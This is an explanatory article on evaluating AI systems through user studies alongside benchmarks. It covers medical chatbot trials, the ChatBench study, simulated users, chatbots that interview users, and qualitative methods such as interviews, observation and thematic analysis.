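# Qualitative evaluation of AI systems: user understanding, trust and effective use alongside benchmarks

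## What can user studies measure that benchmarks cannot?

Qualitative evaluation of AI systems is the study of how people understand, trust and use them. It complements the more familiar benchmarks, which test a system on its own with a set of questions and an answer key. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same system, because a person using it has to decide what to ask, interpret the reply and choose whether to act on it.

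In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK read short written cases of illness and were asked to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Most had help from a chatbot built on a large language model. One participant, given a case of gallstones, never told the chatbot where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it came, all of which may point to gallstones. In other conversations, the chatbot named a relevant condition, but the participant left it out of the final answer.

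The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the same models. This gave an *AI-alone score*, which measures how well the system does the task without a user. The *user-with-AI score* measures how well people do the same task when they can use the system. For naming a relevant condition, the AI-alone score was 94.9% and the user-with-AI score was under 34.5%. The models were from 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

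A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Orr and Kang (2024) quote a definition that also requires a research community to adopt the dataset and metric as its shared framework for comparing methods. MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, is a well-known example. Benchmarks mostly report AI-alone scores, but such scores can also come from other tests. Bean and colleagues had doctors write ten new cases so that models and users would face the same task. If they had only compared users' results with models' exam results, a gap could have come from the different questions as easily as from the presence of a user.

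### Understanding, trust and effective use

A developer can tell from a low user-with-AI score that something went wrong between the person and the system, but can tell little about what it was. To find out, researchers have to look separately at what users believe, how they feel about the system and what they do with it.

*Understanding* concerns a user's beliefs about how the system works, what it does well and when it fails. These beliefs make up the user's *mental model*. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Effective use* covers behaviour and its results, including *reliance*, the observable act of following a system's advice or accepting its work.

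Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Because any of these steps can fail, they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

Their review gives examples of several such failures. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew, who trusted it without understanding what it was doing, let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them. Other operators trust a system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

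The remaining combinations of understanding, trust and effective use occur in everyday life. Most drivers reach the right address by satellite navigation without knowing how the device picks a route. An employee whose manager requires a reliable tool may get good work out of it while still doubting it. A student may know that chatbots sometimes invent references and still paste one into an essay the night before a deadline.

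In the medical experiment, participants who used OpenAI's GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. Yet the GPT-4o users chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. Willingness to recommend is only an indirect sign of trust, but a company that asked its users only about that would have considered the product a success.

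### Two senses of "qualitative"

In the narrow sense, qualitative data are words and observations from interviews, notes on people at work, transcripts and documents. Researchers interpret them and report them as quotations and narrative. In *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*, a Stanford lecture, Yang says that researchers use quantitative methods to find out "what" happened and qualitative methods to find out "why". The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) divides the work in the same way in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). Evaluators first sort test results by category to locate the failures, then read logs and conversations to find the causes.

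In the broad sense, an assessment is qualitative when it centres on human experience or use, even if the result is a number. A trust score from a questionnaire is qualitative only in this broad sense. The broad and narrow senses are easy to confuse. Yang's lecture lists surveys among the quantitative methods, but a few slides earlier it gives a survey of 410 software developers as its example of a qualitative study.

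Both kinds belong to the subject, and good studies often combine them. Bean and colleagues scored 2,400 responses for accuracy and closely read 30 of the transcripts, chosen at random. Below, "qualitative data" and "qualitative methods" refer to words, observations and their interpretation. A "user study" is any assessment in which people take part, whatever form the results take.

### Constructs, validity and reliability

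Trust and understanding are what social scientists call *constructs*, things a researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Researchers have to infer them from what they can observe, such as people's answers to questions or choices in a task, and the inference can be wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain how with an everyday quantity, a person's height. Measure someone several times with a ruler and the readings will differ a little, because the ruler tilts or the marks are coarse. Each reading is the true height plus an error:

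ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is its error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Less scatter makes a measure more *reliable*, which means it gives more consistent results when someone repeats it or another person applies it.

Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do so more often and by more. A profile shows the same height on every visit, so the measure is repeatable, but averaging cannot correct the errors because they tend to be in the same direction. The measure therefore has low *validity*, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a measure.

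Validity also depends on the purpose of a measurement. A person's height is usually measured without shoes, but shoes count for someone designing a workspace, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may be what matters. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use a measure in a new context. The questions in MedQA, for example, come from exams for future doctors. Even if they test those candidates well, researchers need separate evidence to conclude from a model's score that patients who consult it will end up at the right clinic.

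Wallach and colleagues also separate the steps in turning a concept into a measurement. To measure trust, researchers would start with the everyday notion, which has many meanings, and narrow it to an explicit definition, such as Lee and See's. They would then build an instrument, perhaps a questionnaire with a scoring rule, and apply it to get measurements. Two people who disagree about a trust score may be disagreeing about the definition or about the questionnaire. Wallach and colleagues want to keep those disputes apart, partly because users and other non-specialists can contribute to discussions about the definition but are often shut out of those about the questionnaire.

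### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks were introduced to make claims about AI less vague. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA, one of the main funders of early AI research, adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s. The framework shifted researchers' attention from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete problems on which anyone could compare results. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) argues for more dynamic tests, but accepts that a fixed input and a single reference answer let researchers compare models under one standard setting.

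Benchmark rankings of models can hold up surprisingly well across datasets. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test involving ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. Researchers built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, from noisy web material, matching only ImageNet's size. When they trained the main image-recognition models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. A benchmark is therefore better evidence that one model beats another than that a model is right nine times in ten, but a user deciding how far to rely on a system needs something closer to evidence of how often it is right. However, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*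 (2025) endorses the rankings for models trained on the same data, a condition that rival chatbots seldom meet.

User studies take more money, work and time than benchmarks. The medical experiment paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, less than £3,000 in all, but it also needed seven doctors to prepare the cases and answers, ethical approval, three pilot studies and nearly eight weeks of data collection. The results appeared in print sixteen months after the last participant finished. A laboratory can run a benchmark the day a new model is ready, and again after every change. A benchmark result is also easier to attribute to the model. Yang points out that when people use a model inside a real application, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from everything else. The interface, the instructions and the choice of participants all affect a user-with-AI score.

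Benchmarks are also good at finding what a system cannot do at all. If a model fails to recognise gallstones from a complete description, there is little point in recruiting hundreds of people to describe gallstones to it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should move towards testing human-AI teams, but would keep standalone tests for this kind of screening. It says that standalone tests answer "a different question" from team tests, and that researchers often treat that question as the only one worth asking. A self-driving car, for example, needs testing on its own, but it also needs testing with human drivers, because it shares the road with them and may hand control back to one at the limit of its abilities.

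*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) warns that models with comparable capability scores can behave differently towards users and leave them with different outcomes. It also warns that some worrying behaviour emerges only after several turns of conversation, so a test of single questions would miss it.

### From autopilots to explanations

Engineers met these problems in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. By the time Lee and See wrote their review, researchers had been studying trust in machines for about three decades and distinguished *misuse*, relying on automation where one should not, from *disuse*, rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See recommended aiming for *calibrated trust*, which matches what the system can do. On that view, a design that simply makes people trust a machine more may do harm.

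Machine learning researchers came to this question through work on explanations. By the 2010s, many were describing their models as interpretable, often only because the models looked that way. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and proposed three levels at which to test it.

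| Level | Who takes part, and in what | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help | The researcher has a specific application in mind |
| Human-grounded | People, often not experts, on a simplified task | Participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output | Experts are scarce, or the question is a general one about explanations |
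| Functionally grounded | No people, only a stand-in measure | A program checks how few features a model uses | People have already validated this type of model, the method is immature, or an experiment would be unethical |

Both the cost and the directness of the evidence fall from the top of the table to the bottom. At the top level, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding comparison between how much the system's explanations help and how much another person's explanations help.

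Few papers on explainable AI test their systems with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, had run one. That figure is probably too low, since the search would miss user studies not mentioned in the title or abstract. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which the paper cites, found that one in five had tested with users. The tests in the 128 papers were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable, yes or no.

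Kulveit and colleagues now propose a similar set of levels for AI systems in general: standalone benchmarks for basic screening, surrogates for team evaluation while a design is still changing, and real participants for systems close to release. Doshi-Velez and Kim's middle level used real people on an easier task, while Kulveit and colleagues' surrogates include AI models that imitate users. In both schemes, the cheaper levels are useful only if their results carry over to real users doing real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed finding stand-ins that meet this condition as one of the field's open problems.

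## Do benchmarks and simulated users predict what real users achieve?

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers often rely on substitutes, usually benchmarks. Some also use *simulated users*, language models that they prompt or train to act like human users. Either substitute would be good enough if its scores rose and fell with those of real people.

Bean and colleagues tested whether benchmarks and simulated users predicted what real users achieved in their medical experiment. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested the same thing using several thousand conversations about maths, physics and moral questions. Benchmarks and simulated users were poor predictors in both studies, though Chang and colleagues found ways to improve them.

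### The medical experiment step by step

The ten cases ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list.

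The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or the control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. Chatbot users did not know which model they were using. For the AI-alone scores, each model answered every case 60 times.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
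| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Compared with chatbot users, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and was also better at naming the serious "red flag" ones. Chatbots made no detectable difference to how well people chose the level of care, which decides where a patient ends up. Across all four groups, 43% of those choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a summary for the general public, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off not using chatbots". That is a fair reading of the results for naming conditions, but not of those for the level of care.

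The scoring may account for some of the gap between models and users. One matching condition was enough, so a longer list had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. List length could not affect the question about care, which allowed just one answer. On that question the models alone averaged 56.3% and their users less than 44.2%, a much smaller gap, which for Llama 3 could have been due to chance.

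### Where the right answers went missing

On average, the three models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversations with participants than when given the full case. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in participants' final answers, as participants left out relevant conditions that a chatbot had already named.

The 30 conversations that the researchers read, one for each pairing of a model with a case, help to explain both losses. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those did the participant mention more symptoms later. Most people do not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask. Test cases skip this step by presenting symptoms that someone has already selected and put in order, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation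 gap". The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis.

Small differences in how users described their symptoms could completely change a chatbot's advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, but the symptoms in both messages were alarming enough to warrant emergency care without that detail.

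Other errors were not caused by missing information. One reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line. In two more, it started with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been almost as accurate. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one noted that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One held back some symptoms and used them later to check the chatbot's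 suggestions, and another steered Llama 3 back to the right diagnosis after it had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

Thirty conversations out of 1,800 are enough to identify kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common each is. People can also interpret the same transcript differently. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters independently scored twelve of the longer conversations for communication skill. When a chatbot failed to respond, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour.

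### Exam scores as a warning

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a standard benchmark would have predicted how well people did with the models. They selected 236 MedQA questions on the conditions in their cases and gave them to the three models. They then compared each model's exam score for each case with the results of people who had used that model for that case. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for choosing the level of care in 26 of 30. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

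A benchmark that is too optimistic can still be useful if higher scores go with better results for users. Here the two were hardly related. Some of the exam scores rested on very few questions (only six for tinnitus), though, and that much noise could hide a real relationship. With only three models, the comparison also could not show whether exams rank chatbots correctly. Even scores on the same cases when the models worked alone were of little help in ranking them. Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions alone, yet it named a relevant one in more conversations than either of the other models, although the margins of error overlap.

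### ChatBench: benchmark questions with people added

Chang and colleagues gave people questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They selected 396 questions on physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics. Their ChatBench dataset contains 7,336 conversations about these questions with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The results come from the main part of the study, for which they recruited 650 people and paid each $5 plus ten cents for every correct answer.

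Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. About half had to try each of the nine on their own first, while the rest could go straight to the chatbot.

The usual way to test a model on MMLU is to make it reply with a single letter, A to D. Chang and colleagues also ran a version in which the models answered in their own words, and then used GPT-4o to extract the chosen option from the reply. They compared each kind of AI-alone score with the user-with-AI score for every combination of subject and model, ten in all, and averaged the differences:

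D = (1/10) Σ |Aᵢ − Uᵢ|

Aᵢ and Uᵢ are the AI-alone and user-with-AI scores for the ith combination, and the bars mean the direction of the difference is ignored. D was 21 percentage points for the letter-only test and 10 for the free-text one.

The likely reason is that these models work through a problem by writing it out, which they cannot do if they may write only one letter. On HELM, a public leaderboard that uses the letter-only format, GPT-4o got just 48% on high-school maths. Chatbot users do not impose this limit, and GPT-4o did quite well on the maths questions when it answered in free text.

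Free-text scores still differed from real users' results by 10 points, largely because of what people typed. In the AI-alone test, the model received the complete question and all the options. In the real conversations, only 34% of participants' exchanges consisted of copying the question almost exactly and submitting the chatbot's answer.

The researchers examined questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on its own in all 50 attempts but that participants using it got wrong. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the participant submitted a different one. In the other 64%, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the participant had asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem.

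In the medical experiment, by contrast, more of the loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. This is probably because of the task. A chatbot that solves a maths question normally gives the one right answer, whereas a list of possible illnesses leaves the user with much more to sort out.

ChatBench also shows how users can narrow the gap between a strong model and a weak one. When the models answered in free text on their own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8b on average. When people used the models, its lead fell to 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried each question first. Unclear prompts made both models answer fewer questions correctly, but Llama made more mistakes to begin with, and participants caught some of them. People using GPT-4o scored below the model's free-text result on 57% of questions and above it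 on 15%, while those using Llama scored below its result on 39% and above it on 44%.

It is less clear why the lead was smallest among people who had tried the questions first. They may have been better at spotting a bad answer, or just less willing to give up their own. Either way, the practical consequences could be considerable. Chang and colleagues point out that a company might prefer a small model that runs on the user's device if it performs only slightly worse than a large one.

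The predictions were weaker still for individual questions. The correlation between free-text scores and user-with-AI scores was about 0.45 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If both had measured the same thing, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with random variation. Accounting for how well people did alone raised the observed correlation to 0.55 for those who tried the question alone first and 0.63 for those who went straight to the chatbot.

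The chatbots still helped. People who first answered a question on their own corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a chatbot and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This is consistent with the medical results because ChatBench used a weaker baseline. Its participants working alone had only their own knowledge, while Bean and colleagues' control group could search the web. Other researchers have since fitted the ChatBench data with a model in which people give too much weight to evidence they share with the AI.

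### How researchers build and check simulated users

The simplest kind of simulated user is a language model prompted to act as one. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and gave it one of the ten cases. They also told it to use plain language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. The simulated patient then exchanged messages with one of the three chatbots until it had answered the same two questions as the human participants. They ran 300 such conversations.

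The simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They were also too similar to one another. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. For choosing the level of care, a case that was easy for simulated patients was only slightly more likely to be easy for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

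Chang and colleagues first gave the simulator an MMLU question and asked it to write the opening message a user would send. After each chatbot reply, they showed the simulator the conversation so far and asked it either to submit an answer or to write the next message.

They then fine-tuned the simulator, training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. A real conversation with three user messages, for instance, yielded four examples: the three messages and the final answer. They trained the simulator on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and real users' accuracy on the test questions. IQA-EVAL is an earlier simulator that uses only a prompt.

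| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI-alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| AI-alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| IQA-EVAL simulator | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Chang and colleagues' simulator, prompt only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| The same simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulator made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Fine-tuning corrected much of this and brought the wording of the opening messages closer to what people had written. However, for GPT-4o, just giving the model the question in free text predicted real users' performance about as well as the prompted simulators did. For Llama, this method was clearly better than the prompted simulators and only slightly worse than the fine-tuned one. A developer without real conversations to train on might therefore gain little from simulating users,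 at least for questions of this kind.

The fine-tuned simulator succeeded on questions it had not seen in training, but the chatbots, the task and the type of participant were the same. Developers would most like to use a simulator on a model that nobody has tried yet, and ChatBench did not test that.

More recent work uses longer and more practical tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent for help. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and seldom showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. This "easy mode", as the paper calls it, raised the agents' success rates above those they achieved with real people. The simulators also gave the agents consistently more positive feedback than real people did.

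*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that Naous and colleagues trained simulators on real conversations between people and assistants instead of prompting an assistant to act like a user. Assistants performed substantially worse with the trained simulators, which suggests that the prompted ones had been too cooperative to expose the assistants' weaknesses. The survey also reports that Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators imitated some demographic groups and dialects better than others. An average score could therefore look accurate even if the assistant works poorly for the users whom the simulator imitates badly.

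One difficulty is deciding what a good simulator should match. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers often compare simulated answers with existing human data and, if the two agree well enough, treat them as interchangeable. But agreement can mean matching the direction of an effect, its size, the whole spread of answers, or how human the text seems to a reader. These criteria can conflict. In ChatBench, IQA-EVAL's opening messages shared less wording with real users' opening messages than those of Chang and colleagues' untrained simulator did, but IQA-EVAL predicted users' accuracy better.

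Developers also use simulators to train assistants, so a fault in the simulator may affect the product. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes judging simulators by the assistants they help train. It trains one assistant with each simulator, then has real people use the assistants and say which they prefer. This standard is demanding and brings back some of the expense that simulators were supposed to avoid.

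### Would better models close the gap?

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and call the results a lower bound. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether users would benefit.

More medical knowledge could not have closed most of the gap in their experiment, because a perfect model would have scored only about five points higher at naming conditions than the models did alone. Newer models might still help by asking better questions, making fewer irrelevant suggestions or explaining more clearly which suggestion to take seriously. Better judgement might also have improved results on the level of care, where the models alone did much less well. The ChatBench results suggest that users benefit from a better model, but by less than its AI-alone score implies.

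*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models helped people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments solve difficult biology problems. Some could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. But the models alone often did better than the people using them.

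The benefit is much larger than any that Bean and colleagues found, and the tasks may explain some of the difference. A worried person can read about gallstones on a health website, but a beginner is less likely to get help with specialised laboratory biology from an ordinary web search. The study was also small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and 47 with a technical background did the coding tasks. Some participants had experience of writing prompts or evaluating language models, which most people don't have.

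Success on written problems may not extend to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where novices with access to AI got further through the procedures but were no more likely to complete them in the time available. Those who used AI more did not perform better. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users lost confidence in its helpfulness, while people without access came to expect more of it. The paper suggests that benchmarks can mislead here because experts write the questions in technical language. An expert user can ask equally precise questions and recognise a poor answer, but a beginner may be unable to do either.

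The format of a test matters for newer models too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines an earlier finding that AI systems underestimate the urgency of medical problems. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and several Claude and Gemini models the same cases in an exam format and as messages a patient might send. They concluded that the exam format contributed to the measured failures. Testing an AI alone can therefore underestimate how well it would perform in use, as well as overestimate it. No patients took part, so the study could not show what people would have done with the advice.

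As of December 2026, no published study seems to have repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment with the same cases, a similar control group and current models. Such a study would answer this question most directly.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

Several newer studies test a different remedy by having the chatbot interview the user. The largest, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots, to which they described their own symptoms. All five were built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions that doctors ask about symptoms, and two chose their own follow-up questions.

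The researchers counted a chatbot's answer as correct if its list of up to five possible diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four chatbots that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead the conversation. Accuracy was 77.5% when the chatbots asked the doctors' standard questions and 72.1% when they chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

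All five chatbots used the same model, so the improvement came entirely from how they conducted the conversation. The participants had real symptoms, which avoids the artificiality of acting out a written case. But only 1,228 reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or out of date.

More importantly for comparison with Bean and colleagues, the study scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not the conclusion the user drew from it. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in Bean and colleagues' experiment largely to users giving incomplete or inaccurate information. But by Bean and colleagues' own figures, less than half of the loss occurred before the chatbot had named a relevant condition. Better interviewing could reduce that part of the loss, but it would not by itself help people choose among five possible diagnoses.

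*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that gathers information before a medical appointment and helps the patient draw up questions for the doctor. In a trial with 802 US adults, both the patients and clinicians who did not know which chatbot they were rating preferred its results to those of a plain chatbot built on the same model. The two groups' ratings did not correlate, so neither could replace the other. The study did not follow patients into the appointment to see whether the preparation helped.

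People can become less careful with an assistant's answer when the assistant asks them questions first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three replies that the researchers had prepared, two of which contained a deliberate mistake. A reply might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the instructions required installation within one.

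People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more of the correct replies unchanged (76% compared with 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). The questions therefore made people more willing to accept any reply, but not noticeably better at telling correct replies from faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, although they were more satisfied with it and felt that it understood them better.

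Participants accepted 60% of replies with a mistake about a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was about something else. Similarly, a patient who has answered several questions about a headache might be less likely to challenge a wrong conclusion about it. However, Zheng and colleagues did not test medical advice, and people may check more carefully when their health is at stake.

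## What do interviews, observation and transcripts reveal?

Zheng and colleagues measured how long people spent on each of the assistant's replies and recorded which mistakes they accepted. Their data do not show what people looked for as they read, or why they judged a faulty reply good enough. Researchers can find that out by interviewing people, watching them work or reading their conversations with the system.

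### Five ways to collect evidence

An insurance company might give its claims staff an AI assistant that summarises long files. Its managers might test how accurate the summaries are but not know how staff use them.

They could start with *semi-structured interviews*, in which a researcher prepares a guide of open questions and follows up on the answers. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, wrote a guide for interviewing students that began with a specific experience, moved on to feelings and ended with general reflections. Their interviewers had to ask one question at a time, avoid leading questions and press for detail. At the insurance company, a researcher might ask a claims handler to describe the last summary that caused trouble and how they noticed. Interviews are good for learning what people believe about a system and how they explain their choices. However,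 the handler may misremember the incident or leave out an embarrassing shortcut, and cannot describe a mistake they never noticed.

*Thinking aloud* relies less on memory. The handler works through a claim while saying what they are reading, what they expect and what confuses them. The researcher records the screen and the handler's voice, and speaks mainly to ask them to keep talking. Together, the recordings might show that the handler mistook a date in bold for one that had already been confirmed. The method is good for finding the exact point where a user misreads a system, but less good for capturing habits, which people seldom put into words. Having to explain every step may also make the handler check more carefully than usual.

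In *workplace observation*, a researcher sits with staff during ordinary work and notes what they do, what interrupts them and whom they ask for help. This can reveal conditions that staff would not think to mention because they are used to them, such as a slow connection or a daily quota. For *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 software developers use an AI agent on 33 unsolved problems in projects they had already worked on. The developers solved about half. Observers cannot see what people are thinking and may wait weeks for a rare failure, so some researchers add another method. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and collected written survey answers from 99.

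A *diary study* covers a longer period. For days or weeks, participants write a short entry at set times or whenever they use the system. The form might ask what they wanted, what they got and what they did with it. The researcher often interviews them about their entries afterwards. Diaries suit questions about change, such as whether a handler who checked every summary in March still does so in May. But people tend to skip entries on busy days, when they may also skip the checking. Writing about their checking may also remind them to do it.

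*Close reading of conversation logs* requires nothing extra from users. The researcher selects some conversations, reads each in full and marks where it went wrong, as Bean and colleagues did with 30 of their medical transcripts. Logs preserve the exact words but end when the chat does, so a reader cannot tell whether the handler copied the summary into a decision letter or ignored it.

Logs can also be hard to get. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let three outside research groups design their own studies and collected the data for them. The groups received aggregate data, which can show patterns but does not let them read a conversation line by line.

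### Thematic analysis, step by step

Interviews, diaries and logs can quickly produce hundreds of pages of text. *Thematic analysis* is a common way of turning this text into findings. Researchers label passages and group the labels into patterns of meaning, going back to the text to check that the patterns fit. Here are four invented remarks from the insurance company, with a first set of labels.

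| Claims handler | Remark | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "It saves me an hour a day. I only open the file if the amount looks odd." | saves time; checks odd amounts |
| Ben | "It sounded so sure that I stopped checking dates. Then one was wrong. Now I check them all." | reassured by confident wording; checks after an error |
| Chloe | "I read the whole file every time. It's my name on the letter." | always checks; feels responsible |
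| Dev | "I leave the medical reports alone. I wouldn't know what to look for." | does not check medical reports; lacks the knowledge |

The labels stay close to what each person said. "Trusts the assistant" would be a poor label for Dev's remark, because Dev never mentions trust.

When the researcher checks the labels against the remarks, grouping them by whether people trust the assistant does not work. That grouping would put Ana and Dev under "trusts it", Chloe under "distrusts it", and Ben under "trusts it" before the error and "distrusts it" afterward. But Chloe reads the file because she is answerable for the decision, and she does not call the summaries unreliable. Dev might distrust the medical summaries and still leave them unchecked.

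A better grouping separates what prompts a check (an odd amount, an earlier error, personal responsibility) from what prevents one (confident wording, lack of knowledge). Ana's label "saves time" does not clearly belong in either group, so the researcher would return to her interview to see whether she saves the time by not opening files. The researcher would also look for people who do not fit this grouping, such as someone who knows no medicine but asks a colleague to look at the reports.

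If the grouping holds up, the researcher might report that some handlers leave parts of a summary unchecked because they cannot judge them, and that others check for reasons unrelated to the assistant's accuracy. This is useful to the company because a reminder to "always check the summary" would do little for Dev. Four people are far too few to support a claim that a quarter of the staff cannot check medical reports.

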